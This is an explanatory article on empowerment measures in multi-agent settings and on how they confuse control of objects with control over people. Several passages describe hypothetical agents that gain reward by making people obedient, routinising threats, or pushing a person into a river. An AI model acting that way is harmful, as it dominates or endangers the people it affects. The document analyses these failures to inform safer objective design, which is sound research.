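# Control of the environment and control of other people in multi-agent empowerment

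## What empowerment measures, and what changes when other people are present

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can change what that agent later senses. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a program. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed empowerment as a general-purpose goal for adaptive systems, to replace goals that an engineer would otherwise have to design for each task. Informally, the goal is to keep one's options open. Researchers have since used empowerment and similar quantities to drive learning in agents with no assigned task. More recently, they have used them as objectives for assistants, because a machine that increases a person's empowerment may help that person without knowing what they want.

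Most of this work studies a single agent, as Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. When a second person is present, someone's empowerment score can rise because she controls more things or because she controls the other person. Both gains are measured in bits, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

Empowerment included control over others from the start, as one more form of influence, and its founders did not treat this as a difficulty. Klyubin and colleagues motivated empowerment by pointing to how animals strive for domination and humans for money and power, and noted that high rank in a group of chimpanzees brings more choice of mates. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) lists becoming the leader of a gang alongside staying healthy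 as drives that empowerment might unify. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) mentions an animal's will to dominate its pack.

### Agents, states and Markov games

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

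Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called this picture solipsistic. Other agents can enter it only as part of the environment, with their behaviour fixed in advance. In a Markov game, every agent has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on the current state and all the agents' actions. Farina (2024), in *Topics in Multiagent Learning*, traces the Markov game to a 1953 paper by L. S. Shapley. In these games, there is often no policy that is best regardless of what the other agents do. For example, in rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can beat any fixed choice every time.

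The same dependence affects the measurement of control. If Ana and Ben act on one state, Ana's action alone does not settle the probabilities of what comes next. Anyone who wants to measure her influence must first assume something about how Ben acts, given his goals and what others do. Such an assumption is a behaviour model. With Ben's policy π_B in hand, one can average over his actions b and get back a world with a single agent in it:

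p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s, a) · p(s′ | s, a, b)

Here a is Ana's action, and π_B depends on it whenever Ben acts after seeing what Ana did. Multi-agent empowerment measures differ considerably in how they specify π_B. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the simulated humans fixed policies for pursuing goals and do not model any strategic response to the assistant. Shah and colleagues treat the other agents' actions as structured noise in the channel from each agent's actions to future states, and solve for an equilibrium in which no agent can raise its empowerment by changing only its own mix of actions.

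### From entropy to empowerment

Entropy is the uncertainty of a quantity in bits. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. It is symmetric, so knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X by the same amount.

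A channel is a rule p(y|x) that gives the probability of each received signal y for each transmitted signal x. How much information passes through depends on the rule and also on how often the sender uses each signal. The channel's capacity is the mutual information at the best possible mix of signals, so it depends on the rule alone. Klyubin and colleagues took the action as the signal sent and the later sensor reading as the signal received. Empowerment in state s is the capacity of that channel:

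E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

The action A can stand for a whole sequence of n actions, and S′ for what the agent senses at the end of it.

When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. An agent on an open grid that can step in four directions or stand still can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box to the grid. An immovable box got in the agent's way and lowered empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box the agent could push raised empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now end in the same cell with the box in different places. They called the box's position an "extra reservoir for empowerment". The gain disappeared when the agent's sensor left out the box, even though the agent still pushed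 it as before.

In this literature, the "sensor" is the part of the future state that a measure counts when calculating what an agent controls. Whoever applies the formula chooses the sensor, and that choice can determine the result. The formula also doesn't require the reservoir to be a box. A person who steps aside whenever the agent walks into her would add bits in the same way, provided the sensor covers her position.

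In an early multi-agent study, *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007) placed two agents with L-shaped bodies on a small grid where neither could move into the other. They varied the size of the bodies and how much each agent sensed of the other's position. Sensing more of the other raised empowerment only where the bodies could collide. Larger bodies also raised it, up to the size at which the agents mostly got stuck. Capdepuy and colleagues concluded that agents gain by interacting and sharing information. But part of the gain may come from agents blocking each other. An agent that blocks the other affects where the other ends up, and if it can sense that position, the effect counts toward its own empowerment.

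Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that empowerment concerns what an agent could do, so the maximum in its definition is calculated as if the agent were free to act and bound to no particular strategy. Effective empowerment drops the maximum and measures the same mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, illustrate the difference with a hiker. At the peak, with every trail open, the hiker has high empowerment in the original sense, which they call potential. A hiker who actually goes down different trails on different days has high effective empowerment. Effective empowerment can equal but never exceed potential empowerment, so *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a lower bound that a learning agent can raise.

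An agent's actions can carry much less information about the outcome when chosen at random than the capacity allows. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. If the agent picks uniformly at random among all 100, its actions carry about 0.08 bits of information about the outcome. The capacity is one bit, because the agent has two distinct options and could use each half the time.

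A lone agent's empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, but not on its own policy. If Ana shares the environment with Ben, her empowerment still does not depend on her own policy, but it does depend on his, because his policy is now part of the dynamics she faces.

### Power to and power over

Empowerment adds together two kinds of power that political theorists have long distinguished. "Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes, and "power over" is the ability to determine what another person does or can do. Bales (2024) uses both terms in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* to clarify what it would mean for humans to lose power, and takes "power over" from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957).

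Dahl begins on a street corner. A man who commands all drivers to keep to the right, and sees them do it, has no power over them, for they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power, because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight on. Dahl turns the contrast into a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that the other person does some act when A makes a certain move, and p₂ the probability of the same act when A does not. The amount of A's power over that person, for that act and by that means, is

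M = p₁ − p₂

Suppose a student named Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if his teacher threatens to fail him. The teacher's power over Jones in this matter is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.98. If the threat didn't change the probability, the teacher would have no power over Jones in this matter. Dahl also requires that the threat come before the response and that some connection exist between the two people, but he does not require that the teacher intend the result.

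Like mutual information, M is zero exactly when the move makes no difference to the act. Unlike mutual information, M also has a sign, which shows the direction of the effect. Dahl imagines a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn, and would have stayed at home otherwise. M is then −1, which Dahl calls negative power. If the father asked half the time, the mutual information between request and act would be 1 bit, the same as for a perfectly dutiful son. A father who understood the pattern could steer the contrary son just as well as the dutiful one.

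Dahl doubted that amounts of power can be added together. He could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could keep about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He saw no valid way to say who had more power, because the acts, the number of people and the changes in probability do not fit on one scale. Bits provide a single scale, which is much of their appeal, but a total in bits does not distinguish control over a lamp from control over a person.

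Neither the subtraction nor the number of bits shows whether the power is objectionable. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them. Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power over someone, and legitimacy cannot be determined from a table of probabilities.

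### The lamp and the box

The following numerical example was made up for this reference and does not come from a published experiment. Ana sets a lamp to on or off, and the lamp always takes the setting she chooses. She also sends Ben a command m, which is "left" or "right" with equal probability. Ben chooses a side b for a box, and X is the side where the box ends up. The whole state consists of the lamp and the box, which is two bits. There are three cases.

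- **Independence:** the box goes where Ben puts it (X = b). Ben ignores the command and picks each side half the time.
- **Obedience:** the box still goes where Ben puts it, but his choice matches the command with probability 0.9.
- **Override:** with probability 0.9 the box goes where the command points, whatever Ben does. Otherwise it goes where he puts it. Ben does not see the command and again picks each side half the time.

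Ana's empowerment over the whole state, counting Ben's behaviour as part of her world, has two parts. The lamp always contributes 1 bit. The command contributes 1 − H(q) bits, where q is the probability that the box ends up on the commanded side and H(q) is the entropy of a coin with that bias. This is the maximum because left and right are treated alike, so using the two commands equally often is best.

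Under independence, q is 0.5 and the command contributes nothing. Under obedience, q is 0.9 and the command contributes 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Under override, the box follows the command directly nine times in ten, and Ben's choice happens to match the command in half of the remaining cases. So q is 0.95, and the command contributes 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits.

Ben has no effect on the lamp, so his score is the capacity from b to X. When the box goes where he puts it, that capacity is 1 bit. Under override, the box lands on the side he chose with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the capacity falls to 0.007 bits.

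| Case | Ana, whole state | Ben, over the box | Plain sum | Dahl's M, Ana over Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Obedience | 1.531 | 1 | 2.531 | 0.8 |
| Override | 1.714 | 0.007 | 1.721 | 0 |

Ana's empowerment is higher when Ben has less influence over the box. The measure does not distinguish her extra 0.531 or 0.714 bits from what she would gain by buying a second, slightly unreliable lamp.

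Ben's full bit when he obeys Ana is the odder entry. Capacity is a maximum over all the policies he could follow, so it ignores the fact that he obeys. If he defied Ana, the box would go where he put it. Effective empowerment uses his actual policy, but it doesn't necessarily reflect his obedience either. Before Ana speaks, he is equally likely to choose either side and his choice decides where the box goes, so the score is again 1 bit. The score falls only if the state includes the command he has just heard. It is then 0.469 bits, which is the uncertainty that remains in his choice once the command is known.

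Dahl's measure detects Ana's power over the obedient Ben, who chooses the left with probability 0.9 if told "left" and 0.1 if told "right", a difference of 0.8. But it gives 0 for override, the same as for independence, because a command that Ben never sees cannot change his act. The same subtraction gives 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the box, but Dahl would not count this as power, which he confines to relations among people. Max Weber's older definition, which Who Rules America's *studying power* sets beside Dahl's, suits override better. It defines power as the chance to realise one's own will even against the resistance of others. Ana controls what Ben does under obedience and what he can do under override, and a measure that detects one kind of control may miss the other.

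Someone who wanted everybody to be empowered might add up the two scores. The plain sum is higher for obedience than for independence, and higher for independence than for override. An assistant that maximised this sum, and could affect how Ben responds to Ana, would score higher by making him obedient than by leaving him alone.

The total of 2.531 bits is suspect because a lamp and a box can hold only 2 bits. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, model two agents in one environment as a multiple-access channel, in which two senders share a receiver. If the agents choose independently, the sum of the information each sends is at most the information their joint actions give about the state. The sum equals this limit of 2 bits under independence and is below the limit of 1.766 bits under override. Under obedience, Ben's choice depends on Ana's,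 so the limit need not hold. Her score is calculated as if he mostly obeys, and his as if he can do as he likes. The sum therefore counts 0.531 bits of the box's movement twice, once for Ana, who ordered it, and once for Ben, who carried it out.

The low score for override is no more reassuring. Suppose Ana's command prevails with probability r instead of 0.9. The sum is 2 at r = 0, where Ana never overrides Ben. It falls to 1.377 at r = 0.5 and returns to 2 at r = 1, where Ana has full control of the box and Ben has none. The sum therefore penalises the noise that arises when neither side reliably wins, but a complete transfer of Ben's only bit to Ana does not lower it.

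Salge and colleagues describe both patterns in general terms. When agents share a world, each one's empowerment depends on what the others do. In some settings, such as a zero-sum game, one agent can gain only at another's expense. In others, all the agents can selfishly maximise their own empowerment and still end up with high scores. Ben's obedience would look like the second case, because Ana's score rises by half a bit and Ben's does not fall. To distinguish obedience from a real gain for both, one has to remove Ana's control over Ben from her score, which can be done in more than one way.

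## Four ways to separate control of things from control of people

Under obedience, Ana's 1.531 bits consist of 1 bit for the lamp and 0.531 bits that she has only because Ben tends to do as she says. This split is easy to see in such a small example, but a measure meant for larger worlds needs a rule for making it. The rule can be to split the mutual information algebraically, leave other people's things out of the sensor, hold the other person's action fixed, or treat that action as noise. These rules mostly give the same results for obedience but different results for override.

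### Splitting the score with the chain rule

Let A be Ana's action, meaning her lamp setting together with her command. Let E be the environment, meaning the lamp and the box, and let B be the side Ben chooses. The chain rule of information theory splits what A tells about a pair of quantities into what it tells about one of them and what it adds about the other:

I(A; E, B) = I(A; E) + I(A; B | E)

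The last term is the average information that A gives about B to someone who already knows E. It is tempting to read I(A; E) as control of things and I(A; B | E) as control of Ben. But the chain rule works equally well in the other order:

I(A; E, B) = I(A; B) + I(A; E | B)

The two orders give different answers. The figures below assume that Ana uses both lamp settings and both commands equally often.

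| Case | Total | Things first: things + Ben | Ben first: Ben + things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 1 |
| Obedience | 1.531 | 1.531 + 0 | 0.531 + 1 |
| Override | 1.758 | 1.714 + 0.045 | 0 + 1.758 |

Under obedience, the box always ends up where Ben puts it, so anyone who sees the box already knows his choice. If control of things is counted first, it accounts for all 0.531 bits, and Ana appears to have no control over Ben. If control of Ben is counted first, the same 0.531 bits all count as control over him.

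Under override, the things-first order leaves 0.045 bits for Ben (the parts add up apart from rounding), although he never sees Ana's command and it did not affect his choice. The bits come from what the command and the box's movement together let us infer about that choice. If Ana commanded "left" and the box went right, for example, Ben must have chosen right.

Putting Ben first gives sensible answers in all three cases, and it matches the order of events, since Ben chooses before the box moves. But that order can change. Suppose Ben watches the lamp and moves the box left whenever it is on. His choice then reveals the lamp's setting, so putting him first counts the lamp's whole bit as control over him, and Ana appears to have no control of her own lamp. When people and things keep affecting each other in turn, no single order is right throughout.

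### Counting only one's own things

A simpler rule is to narrow the sensor. If Ana's sensor covers only her lamp, she scores 1 bit under independence, obedience and override alike. Salge and colleagues suggest using partial sensors to direct an agent's attention. For example, an agent that should concentrate on moving around could compute its empowerment from a location sensor alone. Shah and colleagues build a similar restriction into their multi-agent model, where each agent counts only its own future state.

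The restriction removes Ana's reason to seek control of the box for its own sake, but gives her no reason to leave it alone. Her score is the same whether Ben moves the box freely or has lost his only bit. If Ana maximises this score, she will take over the box whenever doing so helps her keep control of the lamp.

Whoever designs the measure also has to decide what belongs to whom, because ownership is a social fact and nothing in the example's probabilities makes the lamp Ana's or the box Ben's. If the box belonged to Ana and Ben were a porter she had hired, leaving it out would understate what she can properly do. Many things have no single owner, such as a corridor, a thermostat or the noise level in a shared room.

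Even when it's clear which objects are Ana's, limiting her sensor to them doesn't exclude control of other people from her score, because she can still control those objects through someone else. Suppose her lamp stands across the room, and Ben sets it as she asks nine times in ten. The sensor covers only her lamp, but her 0.531 bits all come from Ben's obedience.

### Holding the other person's action fixed

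To limit the means, one can fix Ben's choice and ask what Ana can still change:

max over p(a) of I(A; E | do(B = b))

The notation do(B = b) means that an outside intervention sets Ben's choice to b, so he no longer responds to Ana. Under obedience, the box then stays on side b whatever she commands, and her score falls from 1.531 bits to 1 bit. Under independence, her score stays at 1 bit.

Under override, fixing Ben's choice raises Ana's total. With his choice fixed at "left", the command "left" always leaves the box on the left, and the command "right" moves it right nine times in ten. If Ana uses the commands equally often, they carry 0.758 bits. If she uses the more reliable one about 54% of the time, they carry 0.763 bits. Her total is therefore about 1.763 bits, compared with 1.714 when Ben's choice could vary. Override does not work through Ben's decision, so fixing that decision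 only removes a source of uncertainty about where the box will go.

Subtracting Ana's score with Ben's action fixed from her whole-state score therefore does not reliably give her control through Ben. The difference is 0.531 bits under obedience but about −0.049 bits under override. Adding Ben's action to the outcome makes the sum correct in this example, but this is not guaranteed in general because information flows defined by interventions need not obey a chain rule, as *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) explains.

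#### Direct and indirect effects

Causal inference has a well-developed version of the same idea. In a standard example, a contraceptive pill may raise the risk of blood clots directly, but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. Pregnancy is a mediator, a variable through which part of the pill's effect passes. In Ana's case, the mediator is Ben's decision.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2019) sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definitions for such cases. The total effect is the change in the expected outcome when the cause changes and everything else responds. The controlled direct effect is the change when an intervention holds the mediator at a chosen value. The natural direct effect is the change when the mediator keeps the value it would have had if the cause had not changed. The natural indirect effect is the change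 when the cause stays as it was but the mediator takes the value it would have had if the cause had changed.

Splitting Ana's total effect on the box into direct and indirect effects cleanly separates the two kinds of control. The total effect is the probability that the box ends up on the left when she commands "left", minus the same probability when she commands "right". Under obedience it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, all of it indirect. Under override it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, all of it direct.

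Holding Ben's action fixed corresponds to the controlled direct effect, measured in bits. Schamberg and colleagues note that the usual definition of information flow has no counterpart for the natural effects. They also show that a large effect can amount to few bits. Winning the lottery greatly changes what a person spends, but so few people win that the lottery and spending share almost no information. Similarly, a threat that Ana makes once a year may work every time and still add little to her effective empowerment. Empowerment with the maximum avoids this problem, because the maximum doesn't depend on how often she makes the threat.

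#### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this kind of separation into a way of training agents. They divide the state into ordinary parts and "delicate" parts. A delicate part is one for which it is hard to write down a good reward, and which deliberate influence can easily harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent then learns to maximise the effect of its actions on reward along only those causal paths that avoid the delicate part. In the calculation, the delicate part Z takes the value it would have had under some default action ā:

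U(a, Z under ā)

The agent therefore gains nothing, by this reckoning, from changing Z.

In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the person's position counts as delicate, the reward is calculated as if the person stays on the path, so the short way appears blocked and the agent goes the long way. It will still use the short way if the person falls in for some other reason. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way.

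Such an agent has no incentive to change the delicate state, but it is not penalized for changing it either. The second experiment simulated a service that recommends articles. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences without much loss of accuracy. The drift did not stop, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that side effects the agent has no incentive to produce are unlikely to do harm.

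If Ben's decision is the delicate state, an assistant serving Ana has no reason to make him obedient, but it may still have a reason to override him. In the river example, pushing the person aside doesn't work through that person's decision, so a rule that protected only decisions would allow it. Farquhar and colleagues prevent it by protecting the person's position. To prevent override in the same way, one would have to protect the box, which again requires deciding what belongs to Ben. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

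The designer also has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would happen under a trusted policy, predicting how the delicate state changes by itself, or freezing it at its present value. If Ana has already trained Ben to obey, freezing his present behaviour makes his obedience the baseline. Experiments alone generally cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Beliefs are also hard to observe.

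#### Effects over several steps

Over several steps, it is less clear what holding an action fixed should mean. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI system that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. A different recommendation might improve the outcome only because it prompts the clinician to step in. If the system's later recommendations are held fixed at what they actually were to isolate that effect, the clinician in the model reacts to those instead of the ones the system would have made after the different recommendation.

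Their solution compares three imagined worlds. The AI system's action changes in the first and stays the same in the second. In the third, the AI system's action also stays the same, but the clinician does what they would have done in the first. The difference between the third world and the second is the effect that passes through the clinician.

Even then, the effect through agents and the effect through the patient's state need not sum to the total effect, as Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) found in a later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They do sum to the total if one measures the effect through the state in reverse, from the changed action back to the original. In one simulated case where treatment failed, a different choice by the clinician would have given a 0.82 probability of success. The paper attributes 0.374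 of this to how the clinician and the AI system would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 to the patient's condition. As with the chain rule, each part depends on what one takes as already changed when measuring it.

### Treating the other person's action as noise

Holding Ben's action fixed assumes that Ana can plan around it. The alternative is to assume that she doesn't know it and average over Ben's actions, as in the whole-state score, but with probabilities that don't depend on Ana's command. The score then no longer counts his obedience. Under obedience, Ben chooses each side half the time, so Ana's command gives no information about the box and she scores 1 bit. Under override, she scores 1.714 bits. Shah and colleagues' model takes this approach.

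So far, fixing Ben's action and treating it as noise give nearly the same scores. They can also disagree completely. Suppose a corridor light has a switch at each end, one for Ana and one for Ben. The light X is on when exactly one switch is up:

X = A xor B

If Ana knows the position of Ben's switch, she can turn the light on or off at will and has 1 bit of empowerment. If his switch is equally likely to be up or down and she doesn't know which, the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever she does, and she has 0 bits. The wiring and Ben's behaviour are the same in both calculations.

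| Case | Whole state | Own things only | Ben's action fixed | Ben's action as noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Obedience | 1.531 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Override | 1.714 | 1 | 1.763 | 1.714 |
| Corridor light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The chain rule also fails for the corridor light. If we count things first, I(A; X) is 0 and I(A; B | X) is 1, so Ana appears to have full control over Ben even though she doesn't affect him.

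Salge and colleagues give a general form of this result. An agent that cannot tell which situation it is in has at most as much empowerment as one that can, and may have none. Partial knowledge gives an amount in between. If Ana can guess Ben's switch correctly nine times in ten, she has 0.531 bits over the light. Her gain from Ben's obedience in the original example was the same size, but here she gets it by predicting what he freely chooses. The general result applies only if Ben's action is part of the situation Ana faces. Under obedience his action is a consequence of hers, which is why fixing it lowers her score.

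Capdepuy and colleagues note that an agent normally cannot know what another is doing at the same moment unless they share a source of information. This favours treating the other agent's action as noise. Fixing that action also counts the corridor light twice, since Ana and Ben each get 1 bit although the light can hold only 1 bit in total. In Capdepuy and colleagues' analysis, each agent can reach 1 bit, but their combined total cannot exceed 1 bit. A shared signal would let them divide that bit in new ways but would not increase the total.

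The noise model has its own drawback because it lets Ana raise her score by making Ben predictable. If she tapes his switch in place, she gains a full bit of empowerment over the light and he loses all influence over it. If the calculation instead holds his action fixed, she already has that bit, so taping the switch doesn't raise her score.

*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) uses the same xor rule to argue that neither calculation measures causal strength satisfactorily. If the other input is random, the measured flow is zero. If an intervention sets the other input, the flow can still be close to zero when the first input nearly copies the other, because the first input then hardly varies. The second problem affects only effective empowerment, because capacity doesn't depend on what Ana usually does.

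### Influence as the other side of susceptibility

All of these calculations start from Ana. One can also start from Ben and ask how far what he observes changes what he does. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this capacity plasticity. They measure it with a generalised form of directed information, which respects the order of events. For two sequences X and Y, in which each Xᵢ comes just before Yᵢ, the basic form is

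I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

The flow of information from one party to another is measured by adding up, over all time steps, how much information the first party's signals so far provide about the second party's next signal, beyond what the second party's own past signals provide. An agent's empowerment is the flow from its actions to its observations, and its plasticity is the flow from its observations to its actions.

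An agent's actions are its environment's inputs, and its observations are the environment's outputs. Abel and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, and that its plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. If the environment is another agent, one agent's influence equals the other's susceptibility. When Ben obeys Ana, her influence on his choice and his plasticity towards her commands are both 0.531 bits. If he ignored her commands, both would be zero.

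Ignoring others does not free a person from all control. Under override, Ben already ignores the command, and Ana moves the box anyway. Her environment contains Ben, the lamp and the box, so the theorem equates her empowerment with the plasticity of all three together. It isolates power over people only where there is nothing else to control, as in a world of two agents exchanging signals, where all empowerment is power over the other agent.

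Abel and colleagues also prove that, over the same stretch of time, an agent's empowerment and plasticity under given behaviour cannot add up to more than the exchanged signals can hold. For two agents, this limits the sum of their influence on each other. Ben's choice of side holds 1 bit. If 0.531 bits of it reflect Ana's command, at most 0.469 bits remain that could affect what she does next. If he obeyed perfectly, she would learn nothing from his choice, so it could give her no new reason to change her plans.

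Ben needs some plasticity to take good advice or heed a warning, and a penalty on Ana's influence over him would discourage her from warning him. Abel and colleagues suggest that a system counts as an agent only if it has both empowerment and plasticity, so on their view Ben would be less of an agent if nothing could influence him.

### Keys, money and locks

Control of things is hardest to separate from control of people when the things matter because they give their owner influence over people. Salge and colleagues list money in a bank account among the situations that empowerment can treat uniformly. A bank balance belongs to its owner, so it passes the restricted-sensor test. But money has most of its effects through other people's decisions to sell, work or lend. In Abel and colleagues' poker example, a player with more chips can place more different bets and so has more potential influence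 over the opponent.

Suppose Ana pays Ben to move the box to the side she names, and he accepts nine times in ten. The probabilities are the same as under obedience, so every measure scores a wage the same as an effective threat. Fixing Ben's action removes the 0.531 bits in both cases. If everybody's actions were fixed, nobody would sell Ana anything, and her money would be almost useless to her. That goes too far if the purpose is to exclude domination, because it also excludes ordinary trade.

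The same calculation misses the power over Ben that a lock gives Ana. Suppose Ana can open or shut a lock on the box instead of controlling a lamp. The box starts on the left, and half the time Ben tries to push it to the right, without knowing whether it is locked. Ana scores 1 bit on all four measures: over the whole state, over the lock alone, with Ben's action fixed, and with his action as noise. The chain rule, in either order, assigns that bit entirely to things. She gets exactly the same scores for the lamp under independence, where she has no power over Ben.

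If Ben knows that Ana could lock him out, he may obey her even while the door stays open. Fixing his action removes his obedience from her score, so the key counts only as 1 bit of control over a door. The difference between a lock and a lamp appears only in Ben's control over the box, which is 1 bit when the lock is open and zero when it is shut.

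## Rewarding an agent for changing what others do

Fixing Ben's action, or treating it as noise, removes his obedience from Ana's score. A common kind of reward for groups of learning agents, the influence reward, instead counts only her effect on what he does. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents extra reward whenever their actions changed what another agent was likely to do. They hoped this would help agents coordinate in games where each agent is tempted to be selfish but all do better if they cooperate.

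Jaques and colleagues call their reward a social form of empowerment. Its sensor covers only the other agent's action, whereas the sensor in transfer empowerment covers that agent's future state.

### How the reward works

At each step, an agent receives

r = αe + βc

Here e is the ordinary reward from the environment, such as a point for collecting an apple, and c is the agent's influence on the other agents. The designer chooses the weights α and β.

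To see how c works, suppose that Ben is obedient and Ana has just said "left". Ben's policy gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" a probability of 0.1. The calculation replaces Ana's command with one she could have given instead, keeping everything else the same. If she had said "right", the probabilities would have been 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging Ben's policy over her possible commands, weighted by how likely she was to give each, produces his marginal policy, which here is 0.5 for each side.

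The influence is the gap between Ben's policy given what Ana actually did and his marginal policy. Jaques and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

D(p‖q) = Σ_b p(b) log₂ [p(b) / q(b)]

For Ana's command "left", this is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits. With more than two agents, c is the sum of these divergences over all the agents she might influence.

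The average of this reward over Ana's actions is the mutual information between her actions and Ben's:

Σ_a p(a) · D( p(b|a) ‖ p(b) ) = I(A; B)

This holds because mutual information is the average of log₂ [p(b|a)/p(b)] over both people's actions. The divergence already averages over Ben's actions for a given action of Ana's, so averaging it over Ana's actions gives the mutual information. Jaques and colleagues still use the divergence at each step as the reward, because the agent can then learn which of its actions had the effect.

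The difference matters for rare actions. Suppose Ana threatens Ben on one day in a hundred, and he does a chore on exactly those days. Her reward is log₂(1/0.01) = 6.64 bits on a day when she threatens him and about 0.01 bits on any other day, so her average is 0.08 bits. She could raise the average to 1 bit by threatening him on half of all days, so an agent that maximises average influence has a reason to make such threats routine.

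But she would get no reward for threatening him every day. The marginal policy averages Ben's policy over the actions Ana might take, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. If she always does the same thing, the average equals Ben's actual policy. Jaques and colleagues describe the marginal policy as what the other agent would do if it did not consider the influencer. That description can mislead, because the average need not include any case in which Ana doesn't interfere. Suppose Ben would always choose "right" without her interference, but she always orders "left" and he always complies. She then has complete power over his choice, yet her influence reward is zero.

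### What Ana earns for the lamp and the box

The influence reward equals Ben's part of Ana's score when we split the score with the chain rule and take Ben first. Unless Ben reacts to the lamp, it contributes nothing to this reward. The table also includes a case in which Ben is contrary and nine times in ten does the opposite of what Ana says.

| Case | Influence reward, bits | Chance that the box ends up where Ana said |
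|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 0.5 |
| Obedience | 0.531 | 0.9 |
| Override | 0 | 0.95 |
| Contrary Ben | 0.531 | 0.1 |

Ana's reward is highest when Ben responds to her reliably, and it is the same whether he obeys or, like Dahl's contrary son, does the opposite. Override earns her no reward, just as it scored zero on Dahl's measure.

An influence reward can change which kind of control Ana prefers. Suppose she gets an environmental reward of 1 whenever the box ends up where she said. Without an influence reward, she does better by overriding Ben (0.95 per step) than by having him obey (0.9). With an influence reward, obedience earns her 0.9α + 0.531β, which exceeds the 0.95α from overriding him once β is more than about 9% of α. She then has a reason to leave Ben in control of the box and influence his decisions instead.

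Shah and colleagues note that agents earn this reward whether or not the influence benefits them or the agents they influence. A useful warning and an effective threat earn the same reward if they change the probabilities of Ben's actions equally.

### Three ways to compute influence

Calculating the reward requires knowing how Ben would have acted if Ana had acted differently. Jaques and colleagues tried three ways of finding this out, each with its own causal assumptions.

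**Direct access to policies.** In the basic version, the training program reruns Ben's neural network with a different action by Ana as input, keeping what Ben sees and his network's memory of earlier steps the same. Because the other relevant inputs are fixed, a hidden common cause can't be mistaken for influence. However, the program needs access to every agent's network. Ana must also act before Ben within each step, so influence runs only one way. The agents that earn the influence reward are separate from the agents they influence.

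In the second version, each agent also sends a message, a symbol that all the others receive at the next step. The influence calculation replaces this message, instead of the action, with alternatives. Because of the delay, every agent can influence every other without circularity. Each network has separate outputs for actions and messages. The acting policy learns only from environmental reward, and the influence reward trains only the message policy.

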